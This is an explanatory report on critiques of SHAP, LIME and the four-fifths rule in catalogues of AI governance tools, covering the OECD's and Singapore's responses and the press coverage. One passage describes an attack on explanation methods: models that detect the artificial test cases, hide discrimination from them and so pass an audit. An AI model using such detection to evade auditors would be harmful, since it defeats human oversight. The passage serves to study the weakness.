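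The arithmetic is correct, but whether the result counts as a failure depends on what the user wants to know. Zero is a defensible measure of how far A moves the prediction from the average, since A raises it in one order and lowers it in the other, but it is badly wrong as a measure of whether A determines the prediction. These papers also prove that such cases exist but do not show that they are common.

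The researchers have changed their view. In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called Shapley values for explainability, and every tool built on them, "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributed the problem to the choice of payoff, the v in the formula. Létoffé and colleagues now keep Shapley's formula and base the payoff on which features guarantee the prediction, though the payoffs proposed in 2024 are at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

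*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method of ranking features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. For example, two equally accurate models might differ in that one relies on income and the other on a feature strongly correlated with income. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model, so it would not be stable. Ranking the two features as tied would restore stability but leave the ranking incomplete. A bank that retrains its model could therefore report a different main reason for its decisions with no change in accuracy. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability.

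### The case for using them anyway

SHAP's defenders can cite *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), which proves that only Shapley values satisfy a certain set of properties, including that the scores add up to the prediction and that features with equal contributions get equal credit. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley's formula once someone has chosen a payoff, but it doesn't help them choose one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey from July, still lists that choice as having a substantial effect on the results.

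The case for using SHAP and LIME is stronger in debugging than in justifying decisions. If either method gives a high score to a watermark on an X-ray, a developer can remove the watermark, rerun the model and find out whether it matters. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might help to guide such investigations, though they doubt that the values directly answer any specific question. A misleading score wastes some of a developer's time, but it could lead a rejected applicant to change the wrong thing. Both methods also work best with simple models and tabular data, which many credit models use.

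Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should "if possible" use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, instead of complex models with explanations added afterwards. An interpretable model is the better choice where it performs equally well. But an agency that buys a finished system may have no say in its design, and an image has no short list of meaningful features from which to build an interpretable model. Interpretable models can also mislead people. In an experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, people who saw a clear model with few features predicted its output better, but greater transparency made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

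### "Off-label" or "unsuitable"

SHAP and LIME were both built to explain models, so "off-label" is a poor fit. By 1987, before SHAP existed, statisticians had proposed the same kind of averaging to measure the importance of variables in regression.

"Unsuitable" is the better criticism if the critic names the task. SHAP is unsuitable for telling applicants what to change, and its marginal version is unsuitable for finding proxies. "Off-label" does describe some uses of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. SHAP's makers designed it to explain predictions, and a score of zero does not support that conclusion.

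### What official users see

Singapore's AI Verify software includes SHAP results in the reports it produces for companies. A sample report, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), covers a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. A bar chart ranks eight features, including income, age, gender and race, by their absolute SHAP values across all predictions. The text below the chart states that these features "contribute 100.00% towards the final predictions" and suggests that the company consider sharing them with stakeholders.

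If the model has only eight inputs, that figure would be 100% whether the model was good or bad. Elsewhere the sample lists this model's accuracy as 50%. Because the bars show absolute values, a reader cannot tell whether being a woman raised or lowered the predicted risk. The explanation page has no warning about correlated features and does not identify the version of SHAP.

The model's file name also shows that it is a logistic regression, a simple type whose coefficients an analyst can read directly. SHAP is safest and least necessary with models like this. AI Verify does include a separate check, close to Rudin's position, that a company shows a preference for interpretable models and records its reasons for choosing a less explainable one.

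The ICO's guidance is more careful with these methods. *Annexe 3* lists each method's uses alongside its limits and treats both methods as supplements to an explanation. It warns that small changes to LIME's neighbourhood can lead to "greatly diverging explanations". It says SHAP gives a fuller picture of feature influence than any other after-the-fact tool, but cautions that the sampling assumes features are independent and that faster approximations are less accurate.

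The annexe was still on the ICO's website in July 2026, under a notice about the UK's 2025 data law. Its text is older, since it describes a 2018 successor to LIME as recent. It does not cover the impossibility theorems. For people who want to know how to get a better decision, it describes counterfactual explanations and advises using them alongside other methods.

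## What the report recommended and how institutions responded

The OECD's catalogue also describes SHAP, but without the ICO's warnings. Kaye and Dixon singled out the catalogue because it is among the largest of its kind and because governments look to the OECD for guidance. They also used it as the model for their most detailed recommendation, a standard for the information any catalogue should include about a tool.

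### The 15 flagged entries

Kaye and Dixon flag nine entries for SHAP, three for LIME and three for the four-fifths rule, 15 in total. The "at least 12" in their findings matches the combined count for SHAP and LIME.

Counting catalogue pages gives a total of 17, while counting distinct methods and packages gives 13. SHAP and LIME each appear twice in the list because the catalogue has each as both a metric and a tool. AI Fairness 360 and InterpretML, a Microsoft package that includes both SHAP and LIME, each appear only once, even though the footnotes cite two catalogue pages for each. The link in the second LIME entry ends in "artificial-life-simulator", so either the OECD filed LIME under the wrong address or Kaye and Dixon linked to the wrong page.

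Two of the nine SHAP entries, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, serve a different purpose from SHAP. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the players in Data Shapley are the sources of a model's training data, and the payoff is the model's performance after training on them. Suppose two hospitals supply identical patient records, and a model is 50% accurate without them and 70% accurate with either set or both. The first hospital to join adds 20 percentage points and the second adds nothing, so each hospital's value, averaged over both orders, is 10 points.

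*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) generalises the method by dropping the requirement that the values add up to the total. The user can then choose how much weight to give a record's effect on small training sets relative to its effect on large ones.

The main objection to SHAP is that its scores depend on how the software fills in missing inputs. This does not apply to Data Shapley, because a developer can retrain a model without one hospital's records. But paying hospitals by their Data Shapley values would reward copying. If the first hospital submits its records twice, three identical contributions share the 20 points, and that hospital's total rises from 10 to 13.3. Chen and Fan (2026) report that researchers still do not agree on what makes a method of valuing data good.

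These two entries therefore don't belong under a criticism of SHAP as a way to explain decisions. Data Shapley can show which records helped train a lending model, but it can't show a rejected applicant which facts counted in the decision. The OECD's own labels blur this distinction. By February 2026, it listed Data Shapley as relevant to explainability as well as data governance. Removing the two entries would cut Kaye and Dixon's 15 entries to 13 but wouldn't change the count of 7 tools in 18.

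### What developers should disclose

Kaye and Dixon want every AI governance tool to come with the kind of documentation buyers expect with other products. It should name the developer and the release date, report the results of any testing, and state where people should and should not use the tool. It should also cover how hard the tool is to use, what it costs to run and validate, what happens to users' data, and how to complain. The advice to state where a tool should be used is most relevant to the four-fifths rule, because a programmer who finds the 0.8 threshold in a toolkit may not know that it came from US hiring guidelines.

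This recommendation has less evidence behind it than the 38% figure. Kaye and Dixon say they did not set out to study documentation but found its inconsistency hard to miss. They do not say how many tools had poor documentation.

"Risky Analysis" also recommends that developers disclose who paid for a tool, who published it and who can change its source code. Singapore's AI Verify shows why this matters. Its 2022 pilot package included two toolkits developed by IBM and one from Microsoft. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce are among the "premier" members of the AI Verify Foundation, which set the software's strategic direction. All four sell AI systems. Kaye told Hendrix that such companies should take part because they know how their systems work, but should not be "grading their own homework".

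Kaye and Dixon go further and call it "readily achievable" to ensure that a tool has no conflict of interest. Disclosing a conflict is achievable, but removing it is much harder when AI companies employ many of the people who can write the tests. Andrews writes that Dixon helped to create the OECD catalogue, but the report's own author note does not mention this, although it lists Dixon's other work with the OECD, including on its AI principles.

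### Testing the tools themselves

For testing, Kaye and Dixon borrow the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. The table summarises their version, except for the last column, which is an illustration added here.

| Stage | What the developer does | A test of SHAP as advice to rejected loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | States the purpose and context, chooses test data and sets a pass mark | Decide how often a score must correctly show whether raising a feature would help |
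| Do | Runs the tests and tries to fool the tool | Change each feature, rerun the model and compare the result with the score |
| Check | Reviews the test methods and brings in outside experts | Ask lenders whether the test cases resemble real applications |
| Act | Publishes the results in plain language, improves the tool and starts again | Tell banks not to use the scores this way if they fail |

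Bilodeau and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one in the second row, and SHAP did little better than guessing. A developer who followed the cycle honestly would probably have withdrawn SHAP for this purpose.

Testing whether a tool can be fooled takes different skills from checking that it works on ordinary cases. Kaye and Dixon cite an attack on LIME and SHAP by Dylan Slack and colleagues, which exploited the artificial cases that both methods generate. Many of these cases look unlike real data, so a program can learn to detect them. The researchers built models that discriminated when given real people's data but not when given artificial cases. Because the explanations drew on the artificial cases, they gave little sign of the discrimination. An auditor who ran only the standard software could have approved such a model.

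The ISO approach has a weakness because ISO 9001 governs how an organisation manages quality but does not set how accurate a product must be. A developer could follow all four stages and still set a useless pass mark. For example, it might test only whether SHAP scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which exact scores always do. Kaye and Dixon accept that nobody yet knows much about how such standards work for AI governance tools and expect a period of experiment.

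Their other proposal, measurement modelling, addresses this problem by checking whether a metric captures what a policy is about. It comes from work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. In one audit that Kaye and Dixon cite, researchers examined two systems that predict job applicants' personalities. The results were so unstable that the auditors refused to regard either system as a valid test, regardless of what it was meant to show about a person's fitness for a job.

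This recommendation best fits the faults Kaye and Dixon found. If a government wants rejected applicants to know how to get a better decision, an official can see from SHAP's definition alone that it measures something else. But the method requires a clear goal, and "explainability" is too vague to be one until someone decides who needs the explanation and what for.

### A standard for catalogues

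Kaye and Dixon started from a framework that the OECD published in 2021 and added items from product standards, consumer safety law and data law. Their version has ten headings:

| Heading | Examples of what a catalogue should state |
|---|---|
| General information | Name, context of use, organisation, country and date |
| Technical specifications | Type of tool, platform, stages of an AI system's life covered |
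| Target audience | Intended users, policy areas, geographical scope |
| Usability and accessibility | Skills, infrastructure and money needed |
| Trustworthiness | Fit with AI principles, privacy and security measures |
| Performance and effectiveness | Maturity, case studies, validity and reliability, user reviews |
| Updates and maintenance | How often the developer updates the tool, and what support exists |
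| Cost and licensing | Cost of use and testing, type of licence |
| Data policy | Users' rights over their data, and whether the tool trains on it |
| Transparency and conflicts of interest | Funders, commercial interests, donors of open-source code |

In February 2026, the OECD's entry for SHAP lacked information under the most important headings. It had a name and a description, but no guidance on where to avoid using SHAP, no test results and no funding information. Its evidence of quality was SHAP's popularity, measured by 18,717 citations, 11,500 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and 1,800 copies of the code.

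The description is also partly wrong. It calls SHAP "theoretically sound" and names "feature independence" as one of its desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee's list of SHAP's properties includes missingness, which means that an absent feature gets no credit, but not independence, which is only an assumption that some SHAP software makes. An earlier OECD version of the entry was shorter and avoided the mistake, but it also had no warning.

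The OECD gave the same citation figure, 18,717, for Beta Shapley, a much more specialised method that Kwon and Zou introduced in 2022. This is almost certainly an error, and a basic check would have caught it.

Kaye and Dixon's standard would expose these gaps but might not close them. Only one of its more than two dozen items covers validity and reliability, and the standard does not specify what evidence is sufficient or who should judge it. A developer could complete that item by praising the theory behind SHAP and still meet the requirement.

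Kaye and Dixon urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards, to recommend a process for developing, evaluating and using AI governance tools. They also asked the OECD to bring governments, companies and others together to write best practice for catalogues of these tools, but did not estimate the cost of either task.

### Press coverage

By the end of January 2024, at least four outlets had covered the report. All repeated the 38% figure or described it as more than a third, and three overstated the strength or breadth of the findings.

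Andrews, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), said that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", which is too strong because the count included passing mentions. Andrews also reported that three tools explicitly referred to the four-fifths rule, but these were the software packages Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. Only one of the 18 governance tools appeared to name the rule.

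Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting for AI governance* put the 38% figure next to a total of more than 30 tools and never mentioned the 18 tools it was based on. A reader would conclude that at least 11 tools had failed, when only seven had. The headline also overstated the recommendation, since Kaye and Dixon wanted NIST and the OECD to lead the work with others.

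According to VentureBeat, Kaye said the four-fifths rule had appeared in tools in Singapore, India and other countries. However, the report's table links the Indian document only to SHAP and LIME.

None of the four outlets quoted an independent expert. VentureBeat spoke to Kaye and Dixon, Hendrix interviewed Kaye for *Tech Policy Press*, and Biometric Update relied on the report. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary by Kaye that month, and the institute's founder, Abhishek Gupta, had reviewed the report before publication. This early coverage shows that the report reached people who work in AI policy, but none of the outlets tested its findings.

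### The OECD's reply

Of these writers, only Andrews reported a reply from an organisation that Kaye and Dixon had criticised. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, said that the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them. Perset added that it could not vet every tool and that a listing was not an endorsement. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool and was taking feedback, including on ways to stress-test LIME and SHAP. Kaye later told Hendrix that the OECD had also discussed better documentation.

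Perset's point about capacity is reasonable for a catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, but it is a weaker reason to leave the flagged entries unchanged. Kaye and Dixon had already identified them, and Perset agreed with the concerns. The OECD could add a sentence of caution to those 15 entries without vetting the rest.

The OECD also gives contradictory accounts of its vetting. In 2023 it said that its Secretariat vetted submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and it still said so in July 2026. In a disclaimer at the foot of the same page, it says that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". It tells people who submit a tool that it will vet the tool before publication, but says in its disclosures that it and its partners "do not independently verify" what contributors send.

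Staff may check only whether an entry belongs in the catalogue, not whether its technical claims are correct, which would explain some of the inconsistency. But the phrase "to ensure accuracy" implies a broader check. An official who reads only the main text could reasonably think that the OECD had examined SHAP.

### How new entries arrive

By July 2026 the OECD was adding to the catalogue both from submissions and by automatically importing popular AI projects from GitHub. Its page gives the popularity threshold as the top 1% of projects by stars and copies in one passage, and as the top 10% for each AI principle in another. ChatGPT assigns labels such as the relevant principle and the intended users, and the OECD says the labels are then reviewed.

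Selecting software by popularity is an efficient way to find tools that people use, but it doesn't show whether they work as claimed. SHAP and LIME would easily qualify. Some of the data scientists in a study by Kaur and colleagues trusted SHAP because it was popular, and a catalogue that selects by popularity and displays star counts encourages the same reasoning.

The OECD has a rule for removing entries that nobody has updated for two years. This clears out abandoned projects, but a widely used method with a known fault can stay as long as someone keeps its entry current.

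### What followed the report

Dixon told VentureBeat that "with concentrated effort" the field could see meaningful improvements within six months, or by about June 2024. Dixon added that the OECD was willing to help and that NIST wanted to do this kind of work.

The forecast has failed on the OECD's treatment of the flagged methods. More than two years after the report, the SHAP entry still had no warning, and its description had become less accurate. Dixon could reply that the concentrated effort never came. Perset's remarks about capacity had already suggested that such an effort was unlikely.

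The catalogue has also gained formal AI standards from the database of the AI Standards Hub, a British project, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. Users can now consult these standards, but listing them does not test the catalogue's tools. Contributors were still adding tools in June 2026, when the OECD listed a scheme for rating the energy efficiency of AI models. Neither addition deals with SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule, and there is no sign that the report prompted either.

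NIST's work on AI evaluation in the United States also had an earlier cause, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Issued about six weeks before the report, the order required NIST to develop guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, including a generative AI companion to its risk framework. The World Privacy Forum then sent NIST comments that described *Risky Analysis* as the start of its effort to gather evidence on governance tools. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, summarised on its *AI governance* page, the World Privacy Forum again asked for support for a "verifiable, repeatable" environment for testing these tools, so it evidently did not think the one it had requested in 2023 was in place.

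Singapore's turn to generative AI also began before the report. On 31 October 2023, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched a programme for evaluating large language models, along with the catalogue of tests that Kaye and Dixon included among their 18 tools. The tests include TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers questions truthfully, and the Bias Benchmark for QA, which measures social stereotypes in its answers. These tests score a model's answers but do not explain how the model produced them, so a regulator could come to rely less on SHAP without ever deciding that SHAP was faulty.

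The questions raised about earlier AI governance tools also apply to the newer tests. Google's Jigsaw unit helped create Perspective, a system in the catalogue that scores text for toxicity, and Google also joined the Singapore programme. The programme's documents do warn that "imprecise or faulty benchmarks" could cause developers to miss serious weaknesses.

The clearest consequence of *Risky Analysis* is a follow-up series by the World Privacy Forum called "AI Governance on the Ground". Its *AI Impact Assessments* page describes how Canadian agencies, including the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, have used the country's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. The agencies' results are public. Following agencies as they fill in the questionnaire comes closer than the 2023 count did to showing whether a governance tool affects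 what officials do.
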